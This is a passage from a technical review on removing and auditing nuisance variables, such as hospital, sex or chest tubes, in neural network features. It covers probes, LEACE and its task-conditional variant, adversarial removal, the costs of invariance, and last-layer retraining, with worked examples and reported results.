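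Linear probes can miss a lot of information in real networks too. In *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?*, Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026) tried to remove patients' sex from the features of networks that detect fluid in the lungs on chest radiographs. One method applied LEACE to random nonlinear functions of the features. Linear probes then scored near chance, but the strongest probe scored between 0.83 and 0.91 across three versions, compared with 0.96 before removal. The researchers trained each version only once, but random variation in training is unlikely to explain such a large gap between the linear and strongest probes.

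### An adversary at chance

Domain-adversarial training has a probe built in, since the encoder learns by defeating a site classifier. Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, tested whether that classifier's failure shows that the attribute is gone. They trained networks on more than 150,000 tweets to predict either the sentiment of a tweet or whether it mentioned another user. An adversary tried to predict the author's race, gender or age from the same features. (The race labels were themselves guesses, based on dialect and location.)

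After training, they froze the encoder and trained a new classifier with the same architecture as the adversary. The table shows the new classifier's accuracy (guessing gives 50%).

| Task | Attribute | Trained without an adversary | Trained with an adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Race | 64.5% | 56.0% |
| Mention | Race | 71.5% | 63.1% |
| Mention | Gender | 60.1% | 58.5% |
| Mention | Age | 59.4% | 57.3% |

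The adversary's accuracy was around 50% in all four cases. For race and sentiment it was 49.0%, while the new classifier reached 56.0% on the same tweets and 59.7% on tweets not used in the adversarial training. The adversary has to keep adjusting to an encoder that is being trained to make it fail, whereas the new classifier is trained on an encoder that no longer changes.

Elazar and Goldberg found that the encoder had not fully hidden the attribute even in its training tweets. New classifiers were right for 58% to 64% of a held-out part of those tweets. Larger adversaries didn't help with race and sentiment. Five adversaries at once lowered the new classifier's accuracy to 54.8%, but with ten the network could no longer learn the main task.

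Barrett, Kementchedjhieva, Elazar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes Revisited*, repeated the gender and age experiments and tested the new classifiers on people whose tweets had not been used for training. With an adversary, accuracy was 53.7% for gender and 53.5% for age. On other collections of tweets, blogs and reviews, it was mostly near 50%, although it reached 55.1% for age on blogs. The classifiers trained on networks without an adversary also failed to transfer. Barrett and colleagues conclude that the earlier leakage consisted of patterns specific to one collection.

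This weakens the gender and age results, which came from only 436 people. The 10,000 test tweets used by Barrett and colleagues probably came from a few dozen of those people, so even the small remaining effects are uncertain. But Barrett and colleagues did not repeat the race experiments. Even if a classifier fails to transfer to a new collection, one trained on that collection might still detect the attribute from different clues. Someone auditing scans for hospital information wants to find patterns specific to those hospitals, so the most relevant test uses new patients from the same hospitals.

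Later work supports the original warning. Parikh and colleagues tested eight adversary strengths on chest radiographs, with five training runs each, and probes could still predict sex with an AUROC of about 0.95. *BLIND* (2022) reports that adversarial training was too unstable to be practical and describes projection methods as more effective against leakage. On similar tweet tasks, Obliviator has since reduced the performance of new probes to near chance.

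### A probe that relies on the wrong features

A probe can also predict S perfectly and still be a bad guide to removing it. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers Are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, prove this under conditions that should favour the probe. The features in Z form two separate groups, one that depends causally on S and one that serves the main task. A linear rule can identify S every time from the first group alone.

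Kumar and colleagues use a max-margin classifier as their probe, which places its boundary as far as possible from the nearest cases. A logistic probe trained for long enough on perfectly separable data approaches the same boundary. They show that such a probe will also use the task features if these happen to separate the two values of S among the cases nearest to the ideal boundary.

For example, suppose there are four kinds of patient, with one feature for the site and one for the disease:

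| Patient | Site feature | Disease feature | Both features after one projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sick, site A | 1 | 1 | 0, 0 |
| Healthy, site A | 3 | −1 | 2, −2 |
| Sick, site B | −3 | 1 | −2, 2 |
| Healthy, site B | −1 | −1 | 0, 0 |

The site feature is positive at A and negative at B, so it identifies the site perfectly. But a boundary at 0 on that feature lies only 1 unit from the nearest patients. The sum of the two features identifies the site just as well, and its boundary lies 1.41 units from all four kinds of patient. The max-margin probe therefore uses the sum.

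Nullspace projection then removes that sum, which gives the last column. Sick patients from A and healthy patients from B now have identical features, so no classifier can tell them apart. The features of the other two kinds of patient still reveal their site. A second round of projection would set every feature to zero.

The choice of probe causes this damage. If all four kinds of patient were equally common, LEACE would keep the disease feature and replace the site feature with the negative of the disease feature, leaving no trace of the site. LEACE would lose this advantage if one site had more sick patients, because the disease feature would then correlate with the site.

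Kumar and colleagues prove that, in adversarial training with a linear encoder, an encoder that keeps part of the unwanted attribute can leave the adversary exactly as accurate as the ideal encoder does, while giving the task classifier a wider margin. Under a further assumption about the cases nearest the boundary, this encoder also scores better than the ideal one on the training objective.

Their experiments resemble Antonsson and Melsted's test with false batches, because they applied removal methods where there was nothing to remove. They started with classifiers that did not use the unwanted attribute, having trained them only on cases that shared one value of it. The four tasks were:

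- whether one sentence contradicts another, where the unwanted attribute was the presence of words such as "never"
- whether a tweet mentions another user, where it was the author's gender
- whether a tweet is positive, where it was the author's race
- whether an artificial sentence contains a number word, where it was the length of the sentence.

They also varied how often the label and the attribute agreed, from 50% (no association) upwards. On the artificial sentences, repeated nullspace projection eventually reduced a perfect classifier to guessing at every level of association. On contradictions, it did so at every level except 50%. On both tweet tasks, accuracy fell below 60% whenever there was an association. They kept the task classifier fixed while editing its features. This can exaggerate the damage, because retraining can compensate for some changes. But a fall in accuracy after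 projection is not enough to show that a classifier had been using the attribute.

Stopping the removal as soon as task accuracy falls doesn't solve the problem. On artificial sentences with 80% agreement, the classifier had started to depend on length by that point. Changing a sentence's length moved the predicted probability by about 25 percentage points, more than before any removal.

To measure dependence on the attribute in real text, Kumar and colleagues looked at the minority cases, where the usual association between label and attribute fails. Their spuriousness score is

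|1 − (classifier's accuracy on minority cases) / (clean classifier's accuracy on them)|

If the two accuracies are 60% and 80%, the score is 0.25. Adversarial training lowered the score for contradictions but left it well above zero, and made no significant difference on either tweet task. The training could also make a clean classifier start using the attribute.

The association also raises the baseline for a probe, because the label helps predict the attribute. On contradictions, the probe's accuracy after adversarial training fell only to about the rate at which the label and attribute agree. This would happen if only task information remained, but features that still contained part of the attribute could give the same accuracy.

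### A probe that learns the variable itself

Stronger probes are less likely to miss S, but their high accuracy may reflect what they have memorised rather than what the network has computed. Hewitt and Liang (2019) raise this problem in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. For example, a probe might predict each word's part of speech from a language model's features. Because the same words recur throughout a text, the probe could recognise each word and memorise its usual part of speech.

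The control task gives every distinct word a random tag and uses that tag wherever the word occurs. The language model can't have learned these tags, so the probe has to memorise them. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

| Probe | Part of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
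| Neural network with 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large neural network gained almost nothing on the real task but was much better at memorising. Using fewer hidden units, penalising large weights and training on fewer sentences could each improve selectivity. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the probe during training, did not improve it consistently.

Selectivity can also change comparisons between layers. The linear probe was slightly less accurate on the language model's second layer than on its first (96.6% against 97.2%), but more selective (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that accuracy was slightly higher on the first layer because that layer makes individual words easier to recognise.

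In an audit for hospital information, a probe could memorise patients. If scans of one person appear in both the training and the test data, a flexible probe can identify the person and output the hospital it learned for them. Training the probe to predict a random label assigned to each patient would reveal this. Testing on new patients prevents it, because the probe has not learned any labels for them.

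Training and testing the probe on different patients is better than weakening the probe, because a weaker probe might miss what remains of S. If Z is independent of S, even the most flexible probe can't beat guessing on independent test cases, except by luck. An auditor can therefore use large probes without mistaking memorisation for leakage.

Control tasks also have limits. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that works by prompting the language model. The probe scored 74.48% on random tags, which would make it the least selective in the comparison, but other tests in the paper suggested the opposite. The paper's explanation is that the language model's own representations may help with the random tags, so a high control score doesn't reflect the probe alone.

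A selective probe can also use the wrong features. *Understanding AI from the Inside* treats high selectivity as a sign that a representation encodes the property being probed. That inference is too strong when variables are confounded, because a linear probe with little capacity to memorise could still predict the hospital from signs of disease.

**Permuted labels**, which Marzi and colleagues used to test for site effects, show how well a retrained probe scores when the labels are unrelated to the representation. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) averages the results of ten shuffles. Ten shuffles give a rough baseline, but a p-value below 1/11 (about 0.09) requires more, such as the 5,000 that Marzi and colleagues used.

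The shuffling must happen before training. Barrett and colleagues report accuracies near 50% on test data with shuffled labels, but according to their table, the classifier was trained on the real labels. Any classifier would score about 50% in that test, so the result can't show whether their classifier was too flexible.

Shuffling labels only within groups, as Marzi and colleagues did with age bands, gives a control that keeps whatever can be predicted from the group. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether inserting a hidden state from a language model's reasoning will succeed. Early states succeed more often than late ones, so a probe could score well from a state's position alone. The researchers therefore made their control by shuffling labels only among states at the same position. On average, the real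 probes' AUROC was 0.28 higher than the control's in one model and 0.26 higher in another, so position alone did not explain their success.

**Learning curves** show whether a probe failed because it had too little training data. Suppose Z has 1,000 independent features with variance 1, and the average features of two equally common sites are a distance of 1 apart, with the difference spread evenly over all the features. A simple linear probe estimates the two averages and assigns each new scan to the nearer one. Its expected accuracy is approximately:

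| Training scans | Accuracy on new scans |
|---|---|
| 100 | 53% |
| 1,000 | 59% |
| 10,000 | 66% |
| 100,000 | 69% |

With 100 training scans, errors in the 1,000 estimated averages hide most of the difference. If the researcher also had only 100 test scans, the margin of error would be about 10 percentage points, so 53% accuracy would look like chance. If accuracy is still rising at the largest available sample, more data would probably reveal more. Accuracy that stays at chance as the sample grows is more reassuring, but only for that type of probe. Sample size mattered in the same way when Simai and colleagues tested edited tweet features for dialect.

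Small training sets make probes more selective in some of Hewitt and Liang's experiments, but they are the wrong choice for showing that nothing remains. That claim also needs an upper limit on how much the probe could have missed. Parikh and colleagues accept an AUROC as near chance only if the upper end of its confidence interval is at most 0.55. They applied this rule to predictions of sex from two models' disease scores, among patients with the same diagnosis. In one training run, the AUROC for predicting sex was 0.515 for the model that detects fluid in the lungs and 0.514 for the one that detects an enlarged heart. The upper ends of the intervals were 0.540 and 0.557, so only the first model passed.

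## What does complete invariance cost, and what do common audits miss?

If every trace of the hospital were removed from a network's features, no probe could identify the hospital better than by guessing. But if disease rates differed between hospitals, diagnoses based on those features would include errors that could otherwise be avoided. Hiding the hospital only among patients with the same diagnosis avoids those errors but has a different drawback. Common audits often fail to distinguish these two goals, so they can miss hospital information that remains.

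### The prevalence limit

If 10% of patients have a disease at hospital A and 40% at hospital B, a classifier whose predictions are independent of the hospital must call the same share of patients sick at both. The table shows the lowest error rates it could achieve.

| Share called sick at both hospitals | Error rate at A | Error rate at B |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0% | 30% |
| 25% | 15% | 15% |
| 40% | 30% | 0% |

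In the first row, the classifier misses three quarters of the sick patients at B. In the last, it gives a third of the healthy patients at A a false diagnosis. The two error rates always sum to at least 30%, so at least one hospital has an error rate of 15% or more. Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, prove the general result:

error rate at A + error rate at B ≥ |P(Y = 1 | S = A) − P(Y = 1 | S = B)|

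A classifier's error rate at a hospital is at least the gap between the share of patients who are sick and the share it labels sick. If it labels the same share sick at both hospitals, the two gaps must add up to at least the difference in prevalence, and so must the two error rates. More data or a better network can't lower this minimum.

The limit is severe for the pneumonia data of Zech and colleagues, where prevalence was 34.2% at one hospital and 1.2% at the other. An invariant classifier's error rates at the two hospitals would sum to at least 33.0%. Calling every patient healthy gives a sum of 35.4%, so an invariant classifier could improve on that by at most 2.4 percentage points. The overall error rate could still look low if most patients came from one hospital.

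Partial invariance relaxes the limit. If a classifier calls 15% of patients sick at A and 35% at B, the 20-point difference reduces the minimum sum of the two error rates from 30% to 10%. Zhao and Gordon measured this trade-off on US census data, where Y was an income of at least $50,000 and S was gender. In the data, 31.0% of men and 11.3% of women had incomes that high. Zhao and Gordon trained networks against an adversary that tried to predict gender, and varied the adversary's weight.

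| Weight on the adversary | Gap between the shares predicted to have a high income | Sum of the two error rates |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.9 points | 27.5% |
| 1 | 11.3 points | 28.6% |
| 5 | 3.2 points | 29.5% |
| 50 | 2.8 points | 36.0% |

Raising the weight to 5 closed most of the gap and added only 2 points to the errors. Raising it to 50 added another 6.5 points and hardly changed the gap. The prevalence limit can't explain that last increase, since at a gap of 2.8 points it only requires the errors to sum to at least 16.9%. The strong adversary probably disrupted training in other ways.

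The limit applies to marginal independence, so a representation that is independent of the nuisance variable conditional on the diagnosis can still allow a perfect diagnosis. *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (2019) makes a similar point that a perfect predictor satisfies the requirement of equal error rates in both groups.

### Aligned features that fail at a new site

Marginal independence can also fail when disease is equally common at every site. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) gives an example with a single feature, spread evenly over an interval at each site.

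| | Training site | New site |
|---|---|---|
| Original feature | −1 to 0 | 1 to 2 |
| Who is sick | Above −0.5 | Below 1.5 |
| Change to the feature | Add 1 | Subtract 1 |
| Aligned feature | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| Who is sick after alignment | Above 0.5 | Below 0.5 |

Before alignment, classifying patients as sick when the feature lies between −0.5 and 1.5 is correct for every patient at both sites. After alignment, the feature has the same distribution at both sites, so no probe can identify the site from it. But high values now indicate sickness at the training site and health at the new one. Any rule that is right about a value at one site is wrong about it at the other, so its two error rates sum to 100%, and a classifier that is perfect at the training site would be wrong about every patient at the new one.

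Zhao and colleagues also prove that the error at the new site is at most the sum of three terms: the error at the training site, the difference between the two feature distributions, and the difference between the rules that link features to labels. Domain-adversarial training reduces the first two. In the example, alignment eliminates the difference between the distributions but raises the difference between the rules from 0.5 to 1.

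Comparing the sites within each diagnosis would reveal the problem, because sick patients have high values at one site and low values at the other. But researchers usually align features because they have no labels from the new site, so they can't make this comparison. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) notes that success often depends entirely on assumptions about unobserved quantities.

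Using three datasets of digit images, Zhao and colleagues trained a network on one and adapted it to another. In all four pairings shown, accuracy on the new dataset rose for fewer than ten iterations and then slowly fell, while accuracy on the training dataset kept rising. They attribute the fall to differences between the two datasets in how often each digit occurs. The features could also have become misaligned, as in their example, and the experiment doesn't separate the two explanations.

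*Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) says that methods combining invariance with low training error are fundamentally flawed when label frequencies differ between sites. This claim is too strong when the differences are small. With prevalences of 10% and 12%, the limit only requires the two sites' error rates to sum to at least 2%, which may be less harmful than letting the network rely on the scanner.

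### The worst scanner

Scanners also differ in quality. Moyer and Golland (2021), in *Harmonization and the Worst Scanner Syndrome*, argue that an invariant predictor can be no more informative than the least informative scanner allows. They assume that the features are independent of the site, I(Z; S) = 0, and that the label is too, I(Y; S) = 0. If Ŷ is the prediction, their bound is

I(Y; Ŷ) ≤ minₛ I(Y; X | S = s)

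If one scanner in the study produced only noise, the right-hand side would be zero and no invariant predictor could predict anything.

The proof starts from the fact that a prediction computed from Z can't contain more information about Y than Z does, so I(Y; Ŷ) ≤ I(Y; Z). It then writes out the information within a single site,

I(Y; Z | S = s) = E[log p(Z | Y, s) − log p(Z | s)]

where the average is over patients at site s. The next step drops s everywhere, citing invariance, and concludes that the information within the site equals the information overall, I(Y; Z).

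The stated assumptions are not enough to justify dropping s from p(Z | Y, s). They ensure that Y and Z each have the same distribution at every site, but this step requires the pair (Y, Z) to have the same joint distribution at every site.

A counterexample has two equally common sites and a disease that affects half the patients at each. At site A, the scanner records a single bit that equals the diagnosis. At site B, it records a coin flip. Let Z be that bit. It is 1 half the time at both sites, so it is independent of the site, as is the diagnosis. Scans from B contain no information about the disease, so the stated bound is zero. But Z matches the diagnosis for every patient at A and half of those at B, or 75% overall. In bits, the information it contains is

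I(Y; Z) = 1 + 0.75 log₂ 0.75 + 0.25 log₂ 0.25 ≈ 0.19

so the proposition is false as stated. The aligned feature of Zhao and colleagues breaks the same step in the other direction. It contains one bit about the diagnosis at each site, but none when two equally common sites are pooled.

The bound does hold if (Y, Z) is jointly independent of S. The relation between features and diagnosis is then the same at every site, so I(Y; Z) = I(Y; Z | S = s) for each s. Since Z is computed from the scan, I(Y; Z) is at most I(Y; X | S = s) at every site, including the worst one. In the counterexample, Z would have to be a coin flip at A as well.

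Joint independence combines conditional independence given Y with the independence of Y and S. The second condition already holds when disease is equally common at every site, so the worst-scanner problem comes from conditional independence, not from the marginal independence that Moyer and Golland assume. The problem persists when prevalence varies, because a classifier on conditionally independent features must have the same sensitivity (the share of sick patients it detects) and specificity (the share of healthy patients it clears) at every site. Suppose the best possible sensitivity at 90% specificity is 95% with a new scanner and 70% with an old one. At that specificity, such a classifier can't exceed 70% sensitivity with either scanner.

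Moyer and Golland also treat two different definitions of invariance as equivalent. The first requires that the prediction for a given scan stay the same when someone changes the site label. Any classifier that sees only the scan satisfies this, even one that recognises the hospital from the image. The second, much stronger definition requires that the prediction give no information about the site.

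Their practical advice doesn't depend on the faulty step. They don't want to discourage invariant methods, but they suggest that a compromise between no invariance and complete invariance will usually work better. They also point out that if a label occurs at only one site, an invariant predictor must either miss it there or wrongly predict it elsewhere.

### Why overall and within-diagnosis erasure conflict

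When a binary label is associated with S, informative features can't be independent of S both overall and within each label. He and colleagues show how this conflict affects linear erasure. In their chest-tube study, Y is a collapsed lung (pneumothorax) and S is the presence of a tube, which doctors often insert to treat one. The covariance between the features and the tube splits into two parts:

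Cov(Z, S) = [(1 − q)c₀ + qc₁] + q(1 − q)(μ₁ − μ₀)(ρ₁ − ρ₀)

Here q is the share of radiographs with a pneumothorax. For each diagnosis y, c_y is the covariance between the features and the tube, μ_y is the average of the features, and ρ_y is the share of radiographs with a tube. The bracketed part is the association within diagnoses, and the rest comes from the diagnosis.

LEACE makes the total covariance between the features and the nuisance variable zero. If the nuisance variable is correlated with diagnosis and the features still have different averages for the two diagnoses, the part of the covariance that comes from diagnosis isn't zero, so an association within diagnoses must remain to cancel it.

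The numbers in the study make this concrete. A pneumothorax appears in 88% of the radiographs with a tube and 11% of those without. Call the difference β, which is 0.77. Suppose that Z has just two features, one equal to Y and one equal to S. LEACE replaces the tube feature with a constant and changes the pneumothorax feature to Y − 0.77S, apart from another constant:

| | No tube | Tube |
|---|---|---|
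| No pneumothorax | 0 | −0.77 |
| Pneumothorax | 1 | 0.23 |

After the edit, the average score is 0.11 with or without a tube. But a treated pneumothorax scores only 0.23, close to the 0 of a patient with neither a pneumothorax nor a tube, so a little noise would make the two hard to tell apart. Anyone who knows the diagnosis can still tell from the score whether there is a tube.

**Task-conditional LEACE (TC-LEACE)**, the alternative proposed by He and colleagues, uses the same formula as LEACE but removes the within-diagnosis covariances c₀ and c₁ instead of the overall covariance. With two diagnoses and a yes-or-no nuisance variable, it removes at most two directions. In the example, TC-LEACE leaves the pneumothorax feature unchanged and replaces the tube feature with the probability of a tube given the diagnosis, which is 0.39 with a pneumothorax and 0.01 without. The features then contain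 no information about the tube beyond what the diagnosis provides.

Fitting TC-LEACE requires both labels, but applying it to a new scan requires neither, unlike ComBat with diagnosis as a covariate.

*Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (2025) introduces another variant of LEACE, which preserves the covariance between the features and the label. This variant still sets the overall covariance with S to zero, so it doesn't avoid the conflict. When He and colleagues retrained linear models on its output, the results differed from LEACE's by at most 0.009.

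### The label-only ceiling

Some auditors allow for the association between label and nuisance by asking how well the label alone would predict S. For a binary label, ranking patients by Y gives an AUROC of

½ + |β|/2

which is 0.886 for the chest tubes. He and colleagues prove that if Z is independent of S given Y, no attacker can exceed this ceiling. (An attacker is a probe that stands for someone trying to discover S.) For the two hospitals of Zech and colleagues, the ceiling for predicting the hospital from the diagnosis is 0.665, so a better site probe would show that the features reveal more about the hospital than the diagnosis does.

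The idea has a basis in privacy research. *The Fundamental Limits of Least-Privilege Learning* (Stadler, Kulynych and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "fundamental leakage" for what the label itself reveals about an attribute, which useful features can't hide. The paper also proves that when labels are uncertain, useful features must reveal more than this about at least one attribute. For instance, a network's confidence in a pneumothorax may distinguish obvious cases from subtle ones with the same diagnosis. The theorem covers all possible attributes at once, so it doesn't rule out hiding one chosen variable, such as the hospital.

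A score above the ceiling reveals conditional leakage, but leakage can also be present when the score is below it. Suppose the only feature is S − Y. It is −1 for an untreated pneumothorax, 1 for a tube without a pneumothorax, and 0 for everyone else. With the patient counts from the chest-tube study, this feature predicts the tube with an AUROC of only 0.61, far below 0.886. Yet anyone who knows the diagnosis can add Y to the feature and recover S exactly.

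The overall AUROC is low because it depends mostly on comparisons between patients with different diagnoses. A random radiograph with a tube and a random one without show the same diagnosis only 20% of the time, so perfect discrimination within diagnoses adds little to the overall AUROC.

Eid, Slim and colleagues (2026) rely on a comparison of this kind in *Privacy-Preserving Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding with In-Loop Concept Erasure*. They trained a network to transmit compact features of face photographs, with smiling as Y and gender as S. An attacker identified gender from the features with 54.8% accuracy, while the best guess from the true smile label would be right 58.0% of the time. They conclude that the features reveal no more about gender than the smile prediction does.

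That conclusion doesn't follow, because a second attacker that saw only the network's smile prediction reached 57.4%. The network computes that prediction from the same features, so the first attacker, which had access to them, could have done at least as well. It did worse, so it evidently wasn't the strongest possible. Eid and colleagues fit a separate LEACE correction for each label, which targets the right kind of leakage, but their comparison can't show that the correction worked.

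### Chest tubes in radiographs

He and colleagues used 19,237 radiographs from a hospital in New Zealand. Experts had marked each pneumothorax and tube on the images. The researchers extracted features with RAD-DINO, a network pretrained on chest radiographs. They used separate groups of patients to fit the erasers, train the attackers and run the tests. The attacker was the better of a logistic model and a small neural network. The table gives AUROCs on new patients.

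| | Original features | LEACE | TC-LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tube, from the features alone | 0.934 | 0.804 | 0.857 |
| Tube, within diagnoses | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |
| Tube, within diagnoses, logistic attacker | 0.822 | 0.606 | 0.624 |
| Pneumothorax, linear model | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Pneumothorax, neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |

LEACE passed both common audits. The linear probe was at chance on the fitting data, and the attack on the features alone scored 0.804, below the ceiling of 0.886. But the score within diagnoses was 0.771 (confidence interval 0.744 to 0.797), so the features still contained information about the tube. The whole interval is above the detection threshold of 0.578, which the researchers set by training attackers on tube labels shuffled within each diagnosis.

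The first two rows also show how an overall audit can misrank methods. TC-LEACE looks worse than LEACE when the attacker has only the features, but the two are almost equal within diagnoses. The extra 0.053 is consistent with TC-LEACE preserving what the diagnosis reveals about the tube.

LEACE lowered the linear model's AUROC for pneumothorax by 0.176, while TC-LEACE lowered it by only 0.042. About 73% of the loss under LEACE came from comparisons between patients with and without a tube. As in the two-feature example, LEACE made treated cases harder to detect. The linear model distinguished an untreated pneumothorax from a radiograph with neither a pneumothorax nor a tube with an AUROC of 0.808, compared with about 0.61 for a treated pneumothorax. With the original features, treated cases were easier to detect than untreated ones, probably because the tube served as a clue.

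The performance saved matters less to someone who trains a neural network on the features, since LEACE reduced the network's performance by only 0.021. Much of the information about both pneumothorax and the tube remained in nonlinear form. Neither eraser protects against nonlinear attackers.

**The size of the fitting sample** also affects the comparison. Only 170 radiographs show a tube without a pneumothorax, so TC-LEACE had to estimate a direction among 768 features from about 100 positive examples. In a later analysis, the researchers fitted and tested the erasers on the same scans. Logistic attackers scored 0.564 and 0.530 within the two diagnoses after LEACE, but 0.502 and 0.483 after TC-LEACE. The neural attacker scored 0.740 after LEACE and 0.655 after TC-LEACE. TC-LEACE can therefore hide more than LEACE when its directions are accurate, but in the main test it had too few rare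 cases to do so.

**Subtracting group averages**, the simplest correction in genomics, made leakage worse. He and colleagues tested a version that uses the true tube label of every scan to subtract the average difference between scans with and without a tube. The neural attacker's AUROC within diagnoses rose from 0.877 to 0.944. This can happen because a feature equal to the diagnosis, Y, carries no information about the tube label, S, once the diagnosis is known, but subtracting the average difference turns it into Y − 0.77S, from which S can be recovered exactly. ComBat could cause the same problem if diagnosis is not included as a covariate.

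Two other networks gave similar results. Neural attackers scored 0.723 and 0.731 within diagnoses after LEACE, and TC-LEACE again removed about three quarters of the linear model's loss.

### Eighty-five pairs of face attributes

The chest-tube study covers a single, strongly associated pair of variables. To vary the strength of the association, He and colleagues also used CelebA, which contains 202,599 celebrity photographs with labels such as "smiling" and "wearing earrings". They chose 85 pairs of attributes, treated one attribute in each pair as Y and the other as S, and tested four networks. The association |β| ranged from 0 to 0.684.

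After LEACE, the average AUROC for S within labels was between 0.860 and 0.900, depending on the network. LEACE had removed less than a tenth of the conditional leakage. Most of the remaining leakage was ordinary nonlinear leakage, so for most of these pairs, using a stronger probe mattered far more than conditioning on the label. Without the label, neural attackers scored 0.863 to 0.903, while linear ones scored 0.538 to 0.554. The difference between the overall and within-label scores averaged only 0.003, though it grew with the strength of the association.

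The loss of task accuracy followed the theory more closely. He and colleagues derive a formula that predicts it before anyone edits the features. Let a be the AUROC of a linear model for Y among cases that share the same S. If scores are normally distributed with equal variances, and the model separates the labels equally well for both values of S, then after LEACE the AUROC for comparing cases with Y = S = 1 and cases with Y = S = 0 is

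Φ((1 − β)Φ⁻¹(a))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If a is 0.90, an association of 0.10 lowers this AUROC to 0.88, and one of 0.77 lowers it to 0.62. For β > 0, these pairs make up most of the comparisons between groups. A version that allows unequal separation predicted this part of the loss on CelebA to within about 0.003 on average. It was less accurate for the chest tubes, where it predicted 0.146 and the measured loss was 0.128.

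The researchers predicted before the main experiment that TC-LEACE would reduce the cross-group loss for linear models compared with LEACE, averaged over all pairs. The loss fell from between 0.011 and 0.014 to between 0.004 and 0.007, but the p-values after correction for twelve tests were between 0.056 and 0.109, so the hypothesis failed by their standard. The improvement came almost entirely from the most strongly associated third of the pairs, where TC-LEACE removed about two thirds of the loss. In the most weakly associated third, it did slightly worse than LEACE, probably because it can remove two directions instead of one.

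### Evidence from other datasets

Pont and Garth (2026), in *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations*, found conditional leakage on four other datasets, including one of birds photographed against land or water backgrounds. They trained a separate linear probe for each task label and scored leakage from 0 (chance) to 100 (perfect). LEACE had passed their overall linear check, scoring below 10 on every dataset. The table also gives accuracy for the worst group, the combination of label and nuisance on which the task classifier is least accurate.

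| | Birds | Biographies | Tweets | Online comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leakage within labels, original features | 86 | 99 | 62 | 52 |
| Leakage within labels, after LEACE | 72 | 95 | 38 | 33 |
| Worst-group accuracy, original features | 56.5% | 78.8% | 39.2% | 53.3% |
| Worst-group accuracy, after LEACE | 13.7% | 59.5% | 50.5% | 52.6% |

These probes were linear, so nonlinear traces can't explain the leakage. On the bird photographs, overall accuracy fell only from 89.0% to 85.7%, which hides the much larger drop in the worst group. But worst-group accuracy improved on the tweets, so the harm isn't universal.

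An audit for hospital information would be harder than any of these tests. He et al. studied only binary labels and nuisance variables, while a medical study may include dozens of hospitals and several diagnoses. TC-LEACE needs enough patients in every combination of hospital and diagnosis, much as batch correction needs overlap.

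## Does a network that encodes a nuisance variable rely on it?

A probe can't show whether a diagnosis depends on the hospital, so a researcher has to change something, such as the scan, the features or the mix of patients, and see whether the diagnosis changes too.

### Encoded but unused

Suppose a network has two features. Their sum separates blue shapes from orange ones, and their difference separates circles from crosses. A colour classifier that takes the sum uses both features but ignores shape. A new classifier could still recover shape perfectly from the difference.

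Researchers had frozen a network trained to detect disease, trained a new last layer to predict patients' race, and taken its success as a warning that diagnoses might depend on race. *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* (Glocker, Jones and colleagues, 2023) repeated the test with four networks, including one trained only on everyday photographs (ImageNet) and one with random weights. The table gives AUROCs for telling each racial group from the other two.

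| Source of the frozen features | White | Asian | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disease detection, all patients | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Disease detection, White patients only | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Everyday photographs | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Random weights | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.67 |

The network trained on photographs had no radiographs in its training data, so it can't have learned to use race as a clue to disease. But its features predicted race as well as the disease detectors' features did. We can therefore infer almost nothing from these scores about how the disease detectors diagnose disease.

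Glocker and colleagues also trained a network to predict disease, sex and race together. Its AUROC for race was about 0.17 higher than the frozen disease detector's, but the network was no better at detecting disease. This suggests race information added little to the diagnosis. They found no strong evidence that the disease detectors used race, but they caution that their methods could miss weak effects. Some of the networks' disease scores did differ between racial groups.

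They are wrong to treat a failed probe as proof that the network doesn't use the variable. If a feature is normally distributed with mean 0 at both hospitals, but with variance 1 at A and 4 at B, a logistic probe can't predict the hospital from it. Yet a last layer that predicts disease whenever the feature exceeds 1.36 would do so for 9% of patients at A and 25% at B. The object-counting models mentioned earlier are a real example, with features that matter even though probes recover little from them.

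### Retraining only the last layer

In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) changed how much a network relied on a variable without changing its features. One task was to tell waterbirds from landbirds in images that combined a bird with a separate background. Only 240 of the 4,795 training images showed a waterbird on land or a landbird on water.

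A network trained on these images was 73.8% accurate on its worst combination of bird and background. When the researchers replaced the backgrounds with plain grey, the same network's worst accuracy rose to 93.7%. It had learned to recognise the birds but gave the background too much weight.

Their remedy, deep feature reweighting, has three steps:

1. Train the network normally.
2. Discard its last layer and freeze the rest.
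3. Train a new last layer on a small held-out set in which every combination of label and nuisance is equally common.

Suppose the bird feature and the background feature are each 1 for water and −1 for land. A last layer that adds the bird feature to twice the background feature gives a waterbird on land a score of 1 − 2 = −1, so it misclassifies the bird as a landbird. In the balanced set, the background doesn't help to predict the bird, so a new last layer trained on that set can learn to give the background feature no weight.

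The method worked on four standard datasets. The table shows accuracy before and after retraining.

| Task | Nuisance | Worst group | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird or landbird | Background | 74.9% → 92.9% | 98.1% → 94.2% |
| Blond hair or not | Gender | 46.9% → 88.3% | 95.3% → 91.3% |
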